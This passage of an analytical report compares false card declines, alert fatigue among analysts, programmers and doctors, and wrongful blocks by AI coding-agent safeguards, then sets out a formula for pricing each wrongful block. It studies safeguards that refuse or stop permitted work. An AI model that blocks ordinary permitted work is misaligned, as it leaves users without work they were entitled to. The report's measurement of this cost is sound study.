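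The issuer's immediate loss from a false decline is smaller still. It loses its fee, which Wedge and colleagues put at 1.75% of the payment, or $1.75 on the coat. If it approves a fraud that it has to reimburse, it loses the full $100. An issuer that counts only these two sums has a strong reason to decline doubtful payments, and shops and shoppers bear most of the cost. It has less reason to decline them if the customers it turns away stop using its card.

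### The $118 billion estimate

The research firm Javelin produced the estimate. Javelin's *False-Positive Card Declines Push Consumers to Abandon Issuers and Merchants* (2015), a press release for a longer report, reports that 15% of cardholders had at least one false decline in the past year. Javelin surveyed 3,200 US adults, but the release attributes the dollar figure to a market sizing by Javelin's analysts and doesn't explain the method.

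Javelin called the $118 billion an annual "decline amount". Digital Transactions' *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says* described it as merchants' lost sales and compared it with $9 billion of actual card fraud. The decline amount can overstate lost sales because many cardholders try other cards until one works, as American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* points out.

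In a rough calculation, the loss falls to $59 billion if half the buyers complete the purchase on a second try, as Wedge and colleagues assume. Some of that money goes to other shops. According to Oxford Economics' *Black Boxes and Paradoxes* (2020), false declines cost merchants $20.3 billion in a year, of which $12.7 billion went to competitors and $7.6 billion was lost to all shops. At the same ratio, about $22 billion of the $59 billion would be lost to shops as a whole. If shops keep 30 cents of each dollar after paying for the goods, their lost profit is about $6.6 billion, less than the $9 billion of fraud.

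Every step in that calculation is an assumption, and it leaves out customers who never come back. Still, the headline 13-to-1 ratio holds only if every declined dollar is lost.

The $118 billion total is also hard to reconcile with the survey. Digital Transactions reports that the 15% came to about 33 million people, so the total is about $3,600 each. Of those people, 66% said the declined purchase was $100 or more and 40% said it was $250 or more, so the median purchase was between $100 and $250. At that size, a person would need at least 14 declines in a year to reach $3,600. A few very large purchases, or repeated attempts at the same one, could explain the difference.

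### Prevented fraud and residual fraud

The $9 billion is the fraud that got past the checks. It leaves out the fraud they stopped, so it is little help in judging whether the checks are worth having. A filter that catches more fraud with the same number of false declines looks worse in this comparison, because less fraud remains. If a filter caught every fraud and wrongly declined a single payment, the ratio of false-decline losses to remaining fraud would be infinite.

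Whether to have a safeguard at all depends on how its wrongful blocks compare with the harm it prevents. Residual harm is relevant to the narrower question of how much more a stricter filter could prevent. If the $9 billion estimate is right, tightening the checks could prevent at most $9 billion more in fraud, so it would not be worth doing if it added more than that in real losses from false declines.

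Prevented fraud is harder to measure because the blocked payment never happens. Adding up the blocked amounts overstates the fraud prevented, since a thief may try the same stolen card five times and would not necessarily have succeeded every time.

Verifi's *Authentication Dead-ends* is one of the few sources that give a figure for prevented fraud. It compares $8.6 billion in sales lost to false declines in 2016 with $6.5 billion in fraud prevented by the same technology. Verifi belongs to Visa and sells a service for recovering declined sales. It does not explain the $6.5 billion figure. PYMNTS (2017) attributes the $8.6 billion figure to the research service BI Intelligence.

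Even on those figures, which mistake costs a shop more depends on its margin. A false decline costs the shop its profit on the sale, while an online fraud costs it the goods. With a 30% margin, $8.6 billion of lost sales is $2.6 billion of lost profit, and $6.5 billion of prevented fraud is $4.6 billion of goods saved. The two amounts are equal at a margin of about 43%. Above that, the filters would cost shops more than they save, before counting dispute fees or lost customers.

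### Newer estimates and their sponsors

Oxford Economics produced the $20.3 billion estimate with Checkout.com, which processes payments for merchants. Scrase, Ly and colleagues (2020), from the two firms, used data from over 5,000 consumers and 1,500 merchants in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. *Checkout.com research finds US businesses lag behind in payment performance* (2023) put the figure for the same four countries at $50.7 billion for 2022. Oxford Economics attributed only a third of the increase to the growth of online shopping. The 2023 press release also promotes a Checkout.com product for getting more payments approved, which gives the company an interest in a large estimate.

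Chargebacks911, which sells dispute and chargeback services, made a stronger claim in October 2025. According to Financial IT's *False Declines Are Quietly Costing Merchants More Than Fraud Itself, Warns Chargebacks911* (2025), fraud filters "can" block 75 times more legitimate revenue than the fraud they stop. This compares false declines with prevented fraud, but the company gives no method, and "can" might describe one unusual merchant. A shop that wrongly declined 5% of its legitimate revenue would reach that ratio if its filter stopped fraud worth only 0.07% of revenue. That is possible for a shop that faces little fraud, and would give it good reason to loosen its filter, but the claim is not evidence about shops in general.

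Estimates for the same country and year can also differ widely. BI Intelligence put false declines at US merchants at $8.6 billion in 2016, while ATM Marketplace reported about $264 billion in US card transactions lost to false declines that year, about 31 times as much. Part of the gap is probably due to scope, since the smaller figure appears to count orders that merchants turned away and the larger one covers card transactions generally.

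| Estimate | Year | What it covers | Amount | Interest of those publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin | 2014 | Wrongly declined US card payments | $118 billion | Sells research to banks and payment companies |
| BI Intelligence | 2016 | Sales US merchants lost | $8.6 billion | Verifi, which repeats it, sells decline recovery |
| ATM Marketplace | 2016 | US card transactions lost | $264 billion | Trade publication reporting another firm's study |
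| Oxford Economics | 2019 | Merchants' losses in four countries | $20.3 billion | Checkout.com sells payment processing |
| Checkout.com | 2022 | Merchants' losses in the same four countries | $50.7 billion | Sells a tool to raise approval rates |

Merchants' own estimates are no more certain. In a late 2025 survey of 1,278 merchant professionals for Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), about 65% put their false positive rate on online orders between 2% and 10%. Another Visa publication gives an average of 1.51% of online sales. Like the makers of agent safeguards, merchants have difficulty measuring their wrongful blocks because most customers they wrongly turn away never tell them.

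### What customers do after a false decline

A false decline could cost far more than one sale if the customer leaves for good. In Javelin's survey, 39% of people who had experienced a false decline said they abandoned the card, and Digital Transactions reports that another 25% used it less. These figures are self-reported by at most about 480 respondents, some of whom may have had other reasons to stop using the card.

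Fraud also drives customers away. Digital Transactions reports that 45% of consumers stop using a card altogether after fraud on the account. PYMNTS's *The Truth About False Positives' 3X Factor* reports that 4.42% of consumers were hit by card fraud and 15% by false declines. Together, the figures imply that about 6 in 100 cardholders dropped a card after a false decline in a year and about 2 in 100 after fraud. False declines led to more departures only because they were more common. The 2 in 100 includes only fraud that got past existing checks, and looser checks would expose more people to fraud.

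Surveys about what people would do are weaker evidence, because saying you would leave a bank takes less effort than moving your account. In the Checkout.com research, 45% of consumers said they wouldn't retry after a false decline, and 42% said they would never return to the site. In the survey of 1,095 US consumers behind Aite Group's *Combating False Declines Through Customer Engagement* (2017), those with higher incomes were more inclined to leave their bank. In what appear to be results from the same survey, reported by ATM Marketplace, 59% of millennials but only 21% of seniors said they were likely to leave.

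Fiserv, which provides card services to about 3,000 clients, studied actual card use. According to American Banker, it found that the number of active cards drops by 20% among those with two or more false declines. Monthly spending also drops by 15% on cards with two or more declines in six months, compared with cards that had none. But the cards with two or more declines had averaged $2,100 a month beforehand, against about $850 for cards with none. People who spend heavily for a few months, perhaps because they are travelling or moving house, have more declines and would spend less afterwards anyway. Fiserv also sells an app that it recommends as a remedy.

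Independent evidence on false declines is scarce, and no large independent field study of them appears to exist, so the size of their long-term cost is unknown. The closest large study seems to be one on fraud by Vamsi Kanuri of the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business, which used five years of data on 422,953 customers of a large US bank. It found that customers lose trust and leave when the bank can't tell them who was responsible for the fraud.

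### A more precise model that cost more

Wedge and colleagues worked with BBVA, a Spanish bank, on a model meant to reduce false declines. The bank's existing system scored each payment using only that payment's details. The new model added the card's history, such as its average purchase and the number of countries where the owner had used it. The researchers replayed 1.852 million past payments through both systems and set each to catch about 89% of frauds.

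They then estimated what these mistakes cost the issuer. For false declines, they assumed that half the value would go through on a second try and that the issuer would lose its 1.75% fee on the other half. For a missed fraud, they counted the full amount as a loss, assuming that the issuer reimburses the customer.

| System | False declines | Their cost | Missed frauds | Their cost | Total cost |
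|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 289,124 | €319,422 | 4,741 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New model, first version | 53,592 | €39,342 | 5,247 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, retuned by value | 133,254 | €183,503 | 4,729 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

The first version cut false declines by 81% but raised the total cost by 53%. It missed only 506 more frauds than the existing system, but they were bigger, averaging €122 against €26.

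To fix this, the researchers multiplied each payment's estimated probability of fraud by its amount before applying the cut-off. This ranks a €1,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud above a €20 payment with a 90% chance. The retuned model made 2.5 times as many false declines as the first version, and its precision fell from 41% to about 22%. Its total cost was still the lowest, because the frauds it missed averaged only €15. Anyone comparing the two versions by precision or number of false declines would have chosen the more expensive one.

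That ranking depends on a very low cost per false decline, about €1.10 on average for the existing system. The 1.75% fee is high for Europe, where the law caps the fee on consumer credit cards at 0.3%, but using 0.3% doesn't change the order of the three systems. Counting the cost of lost customers could change it. The retuned model made 79,662 more false declines than the first version and let through €567,000 less fraud, so the first version would be cheaper if each false decline cost the bank more than about €7.

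Fiserv's figures suggest that €7 is possible. A 15% drop from $2,100 a month is $315 of spending, which would cost the issuer about $5.50 a month in fees at 1.75%, or $66 over a year. But the test covered at most 34,378 cards, so the existing system made at least eight false declines per card on average, and the $66 would have to cover all of them. Wedge and colleagues say that customer retention still needs to be measured. Their test replayed old payments and involved no live customers.

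In the same data, the cost of false declines relative to fraud depends heavily on how the two are measured. The payments that the existing system wrongly declined had a face value of about €36.5 million, 292 times the €125,138 of fraud it missed. Javelin's figures produce this kind of ratio. If false declines are priced as lost fees, the ratio falls to 2.6 to 1. If those lost fees are compared with the fraud the system prevented, the fraud is the larger amount. One of the rival models that Wedge and colleagues tested missed €818,990 of fraud in the same payments, so they contained at least that much. The existing system must therefore have stopped at least €694,000 of fraud, more than twice the fees lost to its false declines.

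That last comparison makes the safeguard look better than it is, because the test included only cards on which fraud had occurred. About 1 payment in 43 on those cards was fraudulent, compared with about 1 in 7,400 across the bank's data. With so many more harmless payments for every fraud, false declines across all cards could well cost more than the fraud prevented. The study is good evidence for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether to use one at all.

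### Europe's extra check

The European Union, by contrast, made a check compulsory despite the trouble it caused. With some exemptions, its second Payment Services Directive requires banks to confirm a payer's identity with two of three kinds of evidence: something the payer knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a card, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The check resembles a permission prompt more than a refusal, but a shopper who can't complete it can't pay.

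At first, many shoppers could not complete the extra check that card issuers required. EMA (2022), a trade body for electronic money firms, cites card-network data from the first half of 2021 in which about 22% of browser card payments and up to 53% of in-app ones did not complete the check. CMSPI, a consultancy that works only for merchants, estimated that 29% of payments failed in September 2021, down from 35% in August 2020. The Paypers published CMSPI's extrapolation that €90 billion of sales a year were at risk. These figures include shoppers who tried again, shoppers who changed their minds and thieves whom the check stopped, so they are an upper limit on lost sales.

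The European Commission's *Report on the review of Directive 2015/2366/EU* (2023) judged the rule a success. Remote card payments that passed the check had 70% to 80% less fraud than those without it. The Commission's contractor estimated that introducing the rule had a one-off cost of over €5 billion and reduced fraud by almost €1 billion a year. On those numbers alone, the reduction in fraud would cover the cost in a little over five years. The Commission decided to keep the rule, partly because most users had become familiar with the check.

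This comparison rightly uses fraud prevented, but it leaves out the sales lost because of the check. If shops keep 30 cents of each euro, losing just under 4% of CMSPI's €90 billion for good would cost them as much profit as the yearly fall in fraud. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share lost for good, and some of those sales went to other shops. The rule may well have cost more than it saved in its first year or two, then saved more than it cost as fewer payments failed.

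Later data support the Commission's claim that the check reduces fraud. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found card fraud 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require the check. Payments abroad are also riskier for other reasons, so the check does not explain the whole gap. In France, the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) puts card fraud at 0.053% of the value of payments, the lowest rate on record, and attributes this to both the check and better fraud detection.

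The French report also describes a check that interrupts customers less often. Fraud on payments by phone fell by 74% as a share of their value between 2022 and 2024, while the use of such payments grew rapidly. The Observatory attributes the fall to stricter identity checks when a customer adds a card to the phone, which most people do once per card rather than at every purchase.

Criminals have adapted by persuading people to approve fraudulent payments themselves, and checks that confirm who is paying do little to stop this. Such manipulation accounted for €382 million of French fraud in 2024, or 32% of the total. Across the European Economic Area, payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024.

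### What carries over to agents

The distinction between prevented and residual harm applies equally to AI agents. If a company compares its wrongful blocks with the agent incidents that still happen, a safeguard will look worse the more incidents it prevents. The company should instead estimate what the blocked actions would have done, for example by having people review a sample of them.

The BBVA result also carries over to agents. A safeguard should give more weight to a 5% chance of deleting a colleague's only copy of a month's work than to a 90% chance of creating an unwanted file. The result is harder to apply here because a shell command, unlike a payment, doesn't come with an amount. Someone has to estimate the damage, and the worst case can be much larger than the typical one. Deleted work may also be impossible to restore, whereas a bank can refund stolen money.

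As with payments, the value of what was blocked overstates the loss. When an agent can't upload a test report, the user loses the time it takes to share the report another way, not the value of the project. The user can often run the blocked command by hand, much as a shopper uses a second card. But a lost sale often goes to another shop, whereas no one else picks up a coding task that a safeguard has stopped.

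A card issuer can push the cost of false declines onto shops, whereas a company that uses coding agents usually bears both its engineers' lost time and the damage to its own systems. If the company can adjust the safeguard, it therefore has more reason than an issuer to balance wrongful blocks against damage. It may still be tempted to set the safeguard too loosely when the harm would fall on outsiders.

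Europe's experience is a poor guide to permission prompts. Shoppers got better with practice at the extra check, which required a code or fingerprint. Users of coding agents can approve a prompt with one key, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. The French phone payments are a more promising model. An agent's user could confirm a storage server carefully once, when adding it to the trusted list, instead of approving each upload.

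Card fraud checks and AI agents' safeguards are also starting to apply to the same purchases. In Visa's 2026 survey, 19% of merchants said they had a plan and the technology in place to accept payments that AI assistants start for customers. An agent that shops from a rented server may send unfamiliar device data, the kind of change that raised the chance of a decline to about 50% in the 2020 experiment. The agent's own safeguard could block the purchase, or the shop or card issuer could decline it afterwards. The user would see the same failed purchase in each case, so anyone counting wrongful blocks would need a log of which check stopped it.

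## What alert overload does in security, software and medicine

Most cardholders in Javelin's survey went a year without a false decline, but security analysts, programmers and doctors often work with software that warns them many times a day, and many of those warnings need no action. People who get too many useless alerts may start to respond to all alerts slowly or carelessly, or stop responding. Researchers call this alert fatigue. They have studied it for much longer than they have studied AI agents, and in medicine they have checked afterward whether the ignored alerts were right.

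### Complying with alarms and relying on silence

A person can trust a warning system in two ways. Compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means continuing other work while the system is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because people come to doubt the alarms, and misses should reduce only reliance, because people come to doubt that silence means nothing is wrong.

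Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the effects of false alarms and missed failures on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 scored trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

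| Alarm | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

Students whose alarm often sounded falsely did worse than students with no alarm. When their alarm was right, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, probably because they checked the gauge first. Students without an alarm took 0.91 seconds on the same trials. The false-alarm group also steered worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent, so false alarms reduced their reliance as well as their compliance. Misses reduced only reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) likewise found that false alarms affect both reliance and compliance.

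Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage trust in the whole system because people notice them at once, whereas they may never find out about a miss. The same is true of agent safeguards, since a user is far more likely to notice a wrongful block than a harmful action that the safeguard missed.

The researchers conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses, but their data support a narrower claim. The published agreement rates imply that students with the miss-prone alarm still caught about 38 of the 40 failures, and students with the false-alarm-prone one about 37. The second group was slower and wrongly reported a failure in about 12 of the 40 normal trials, compared with 7 in the first group. The alarm's misses did little harm here because students could see the gauge and the screen showed after every trial whether they had been right. Someone who leaves a coding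 agent running overnight isn't watching it and gets no such feedback.

The experiment also treated all errors as equally serious, and the gauge failed in half the trials, whereas harmful agent actions are rare. The results are good evidence that false alarms harm people's use of a warning system more than misses do, but they can't show that false alarms do more harm overall when a miss means a deleted database.

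### Alarms that are right but need no action

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks, with analysts deciding which of the alarms raised by software are real. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of them in Britain. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false positives and two disagreed. Twelve said most intrusion detectors produce an overwhelming number of alerts.

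The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's estimate. One survey respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. The paper found that the 99% consisted mostly of what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the software correctly detects what its rule describes but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. One rule flags outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly run. Another looks for "drop table", a database command that attackers use, and raises an alert every time one customer sells a drop table, apparently a piece of folding furniture. The analysts can't switch that rule off, because it also guards against real attacks.

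Benign triggers resemble the wrongful blocks that come from an incomplete list of trusted servers. The analysts recognised benign triggers from knowledge of the business, such as which firms it had recently bought or which days its staff had off. Colleagues don't always share such knowledge. One team investigated a flood of odd network traffic before learning that a new security tool had caused it, and the networking team, who sat next to them, hadn't known about the tool either.

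Useless alarms can also lead staff to switch off automatic responses. In 2013, attackers put malware on the American retailer Target's network to steal customers' card details. Target's $1.6 million detection tool spotted it, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff ignored it. The tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that feature. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because frequent false alarms make most security centres unwilling to let software take any action that might disrupt the business. They think Target's staff may have distrusted the tool, but the incident doesn't prove that false alarms were why the staff disabled the feature.

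Analysts who examine an alarm usually judge it correctly. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from their workplace. The employees were right about whether an alarm signalled a real problem in 83% of cases, but they could seldom justify the decision correctly. They were answering researchers' questions, so they may have taken more care than they would on a busy shift. Even so, about one judgement in six was wrong, which suggests that a human reviewer's verdict on a blocked action can't be assumed to be true.

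### How many ignored drug alerts were right

When a doctor enters a prescription on a computer, the system can warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination of drugs or an unsuitable dose. The doctor can usually override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them. In most of the studies, pharmacists or physicians checked overrides against patients' records and published guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate.

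| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |
| Patient's age | 2.1%–87.1% | 14.3%–57% |

These ranges are too wide for any single figure to describe drug alerts in general. Two of the studies show how widely overrides can vary in appropriateness. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight and colleagues, 2013) examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices, of which doctors accepted 40%. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 doctors who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of the 496 appropriate. More than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, and about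 a fifth risked serotonin syndrome, a reaction that can be fatal.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho et al., 2014) examined 4,120 alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors overrode 78.2% of them, and 85 of the 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) were appropriate.

If the samples are representative, doctors wrongly dismissed about 19% of the interaction alerts and about 55% of the kidney alerts. The first figure is probably too high, since Slight and colleagues sampled the most frequent overriders. Doctors overrode most alerts of both types, but most of the interaction overrides were justified and most of the kidney overrides were not. Someone therefore has to check a sample of overrides to tell whether a high override rate comes from a faulty safeguard or careless users.

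Five of the 23 studies also looked at harm to patients, and all five found more adverse drug effects with inappropriate overrides. The studies were observational, and very sick patients may have both more questionable prescriptions and more complications, so inappropriate overrides may account for only part of the difference.

### Fatigue or judgement

If fatigue explains the overrides, people who see more alerts should ignore more of them. Cho and colleagues found that prescribers who received 20 or fewer kidney alerts overrode 70% of them on average, while the 40 prescribers who received more than 20 overrode 90.5%. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a similar pattern in British hospitals, where nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more than those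 who received fewer than 10.

Neither comparison proves that alerts wear people out. Some of the nurses' data was self-reported, and the prescribers who received many alerts may have had different patients from those who received few. Overrides could also cause alerts, because a doctor who overrides an alert and keeps a patient on the drug may get the same alert at the next renewal.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox in May and June 2013. All the users' browsers were set to share usage data. The table shows how often they clicked past a warning to the site.

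| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site carries malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site is a phishing imitation | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Site's security certificate is invalid | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing warnings relied on a list with very few errors. Certificate warnings are often false alarms, because a badly configured server triggers them just as an attacker would. People heeded the malware and phishing warnings much more often. In Chrome, they clicked through 81.8% of the most common certificate warnings, for an unknown issuer, and 57.4% of the rarer ones for an expired certificate. They also clicked through the common warning faster. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of fatigue, though they note that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work.

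Some causes of the gap between the browsers have little to do with attention. Firefox by default saved a user's exception for a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one suspect site and visited another nine times would see two warnings in Firefox and ten in Chrome, giving click-through rates of 50% and 90% for the same behaviour. Chrome also blocked some important sites, such as PayPal, when their certificates were invalid. This removed the warnings that users were probably most likely to heed, which could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

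The strongest sign that people use judgement comes from narrowly targeted drug alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain common painkillers. Alerts rose from 232 in 2020 to 612 in 2024, yet clinicians accepted 60% in both years and slightly more in between.

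Most overrides had an obvious reason, which was that the patient had taken such a painkiller before. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts for those patients and, as calculated from the published counts, 96% (912 of 949) for other patients. Even in 2024, there were fewer than two of these alerts a day across all departments, so they may have been too rare to cause alert fatigue.

"The patient has tolerated it before" is also among the most common reasons for overriding other drug alerts. Browser users seem to reason similarly. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that browsing history affects whether people heed Chrome's malware warnings. Past experience is a sensible guide unless something has changed, such as when a patient's kidneys have weakened since the last prescription or a familiar website has been hacked.

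### Google's "effective" false positives

Some software companies let the person who receives a warning decide whether it was useful. Google uses code checkers, which look for likely bugs in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) calls a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it. This includes correct warnings that the developer misunderstood and didn't act on, but not incorrect warnings that prompted the developer to improve the code anyway.

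Google arrived at this definition after failing three times with a checker called FindBugs. It first listed the warnings on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 44%, but fixed only 640 (16%). Google then posted the warnings as comments in code review, where colleagues check each change before it enters the shared code. It abandoned this too, partly because effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

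Google now sets a stricter standard for blocks than for warnings. A check that stops code from compiling must have no effective false positives. A check that only comments during code review can have up to 10% effective false positives, because developers expect review comments to be imperfect and weigh them before acting. Reviewers can click "Please fix" on a comment, and reviewers or the code's author can click "Not useful". If a checker's "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of its "Please fix" clicks, Google disables the checker until its owner improves it.

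In January 2018 there were about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day and more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks, a ratio of about 5%. The true share of effective false positives was probably higher, since developers who ignore a warning click neither button. Sadowski and colleagues, who were describing their own company's tools, say the 10% limit was somewhat arbitrary at first but has proved about right for keeping developers satisfied, and that other companies use a similar figure.

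Some complaints were about correct alerts. About once a week, a developer reported that one check had miscounted the arguments in a line of code, though the check was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the check's message to explain the rule.

Other companies use similar measures. In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues weigh missed bugs against reports that nobody acts on. Amazon's *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* describes the "fix rate", the share of warnings that lead to a code change in the same review. A low fix rate identifies a poor rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule is wrong or just hard to act on.

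Google's 10% is roughly a share of warnings, so the comparable figure for a safeguard is the share of its blocks that are wrongful. In the running example that share is about 98%, which would fail Google's test. But Google can drop a noisy checker with less risk, because tests and human reviewers may still catch the bug and engineers can replace a faulty release fairly easily, whereas an agent's harmful action may be impossible to undo.

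The definition can also mislead when ignoring a warning harms someone other than the person who ignores it. Doctors overrode 78% of the kidney alerts. Reviewers judged most of those overrides wrong, and the patients were the ones at risk, but by Google's standard the hospital should have switched the alerts off. A company could make the same mistake by removing every safeguard rule that its engineers often override, including one that protects their colleagues' work.

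### When people put up with false alarms

Frequent false alarms don't always make people want fewer alerts. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed staff at security operations centres for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019). According to Alahmadi and colleagues, those staff did not consider false positives a significant problem. In Alahmadi and colleagues' own survey, most respondents reported frequent false positives, but only six of the 20 called current intrusion detectors inadequate, and seven disagreed. The two studies may differ partly because people use the term "false positive" differently. An analyst who considers a benign trigger a correct alarm won't complain that it is false.

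Similarly, doctors and pharmacists generally favour having drug interaction alerts, although they override up to 90% of them, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*. Dismissing an alert takes only a moment, so a rare useful one may be worth many dismissals. But people can approve of an alert system without reading its alerts, so a satisfaction survey is weak evidence that the system prevents harm.

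People may also tolerate false alarms because someone else has to deal with them. Some analysts who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they fear being fined or looking incompetent, so they pass doubtful alarms on to the customer, who then has to investigate.

### From alerts to blocks

An alert takes up a person's attention but lets them carry on, while a block also stops the work. Hospitals use both, so they offer some evidence on what changes when an alert becomes a block. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three levels of alert. The mandatory level stopped 96.9% of 3,427 prescriptions, warnings stopped 54.2% of 68,341, and reminders, which made up 42% of all alerts, stopped 1.0% of 52,146. The hospital's pharmacists recommend the mandatory level for drugs that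 a patient must not have, so some of the difference reflects how dangerous the prescriptions were, not how strong the alert was.

A randomised trial at two medical centres in Philadelphia in 2006 and 2007 assigned 1,981 clinicians to either a "nearly hard stop" or the usual practice when they tried to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, a combination that can cause bleeding. In the hard-stop group, 57% of alerts led the clinician to drop the order. According to Penn Medicine, the figure was 13.5% in the control group.

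The university's review board ended the trial after six months because the near-block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. None of them came to harm, but an alert that doctors could dismiss would not have caused the delays. The near-block was four times as effective as usual practice. However, the trial's main result was whether clinicians changed their orders, not whether fewer patients bled, so it can't show whether the benefit justified the four delays. The two hospitals later replaced the near-block with a call from a pharmacist, who can ask the prescriber why the patient needs both drugs.

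Research on alert fatigue in doctors and analysts is little help in predicting how agents respond to blocks, because agents don't get tired, bored or resentful after repeated denials. It does apply to the people who answer agents' permission prompts and deal with the denials that agents can't work around.

Most of the denials in OpenAI's snapshot never reached a person, so they took no one's attention. But when an agent has no other way to proceed, a denial stops the work no matter how attentive the user is. Studies of alerts are therefore likely to overstate how much attention a wrongful block takes and understate how much work is lost.

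An agent's user complies with a safeguard by leaving a block in place instead of approving a retry, and relies on it by letting the agent run unwatched. If the students' behaviour carries over, wrongful blocks should make users both override more blocks and watch the agent more closely when nothing is blocked. But unlike the students, who could not turn their alarm off, a user who has lost trust in the safeguard can switch to bypass mode, which takes less effort than watching the agent.

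## Pricing wrongful blocks and setting the threshold

To weigh a wrongful block against the harm a safeguard prevents, a company has to express both in the same unit, usually money. The price of one wrongful block depends mostly on how the task ends. The average cost, *C*, is

*C* = *rR* + (1 − *r*)(*I* + *tT*) + *S* + *L* + *P*.

The agent recovers from a share *r* of wrongful blocks, at a cost of *R* each. The rest interrupt the user, at a cost of *I* each, and in a share *t* of those interruptions the task is also lost, at a further cost of *T*. *S* is the cost of support and appeals, *L* is the cost of lost business, and *P* is the cost of the protection lost when users switch the safeguard off. *S*, *L* and *P* are averages over all wrongful blocks, because most wrongful blocks lead to none of them.

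| Term | Who bears it | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Whoever pays for the model's usage | Extra tokens and time between the block and the next useful step |
| Interruption | The user or the user's employer | Minutes of attention multiplied by the cost of the user's time |
| Lost or late task | The employer, or the customer who needed the result | Tasks that fail only with the safeguard on, multiplied by the cost of getting the work done another way |
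| Support and appeals | The employer's administrators and the vendor's support staff | Number of requests multiplied by handling time |
| Lost custom | The vendor | Extra departures in a randomised test, multiplied by the remaining profit per customer |
| Lost protection | The user, the employer and any outsiders the harm would reach | Extra sessions without the safeguard, multiplied by the harm it would have prevented in each |

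### Estimating each term

Anthropic says Claude Code costs companies an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and less than $30 for 90% of users. If such a day includes 100 reviewed actions, each costs about $0.13, so a retry that takes one or two extra actions costs roughly $0.20. Retries cost more late in a long session because Claude Code sends the whole conversation with every request. Text the model has processed recently is billed at a lower rate, but for customers billed by usage, that discount expires after five minutes by default. A user who takes ten minutes to answer a question therefore also pays to have the whole conversation processed again. That charge should be counted as a cost of interruption, since the agent would not have incurred it if it had recovered without asking the user.

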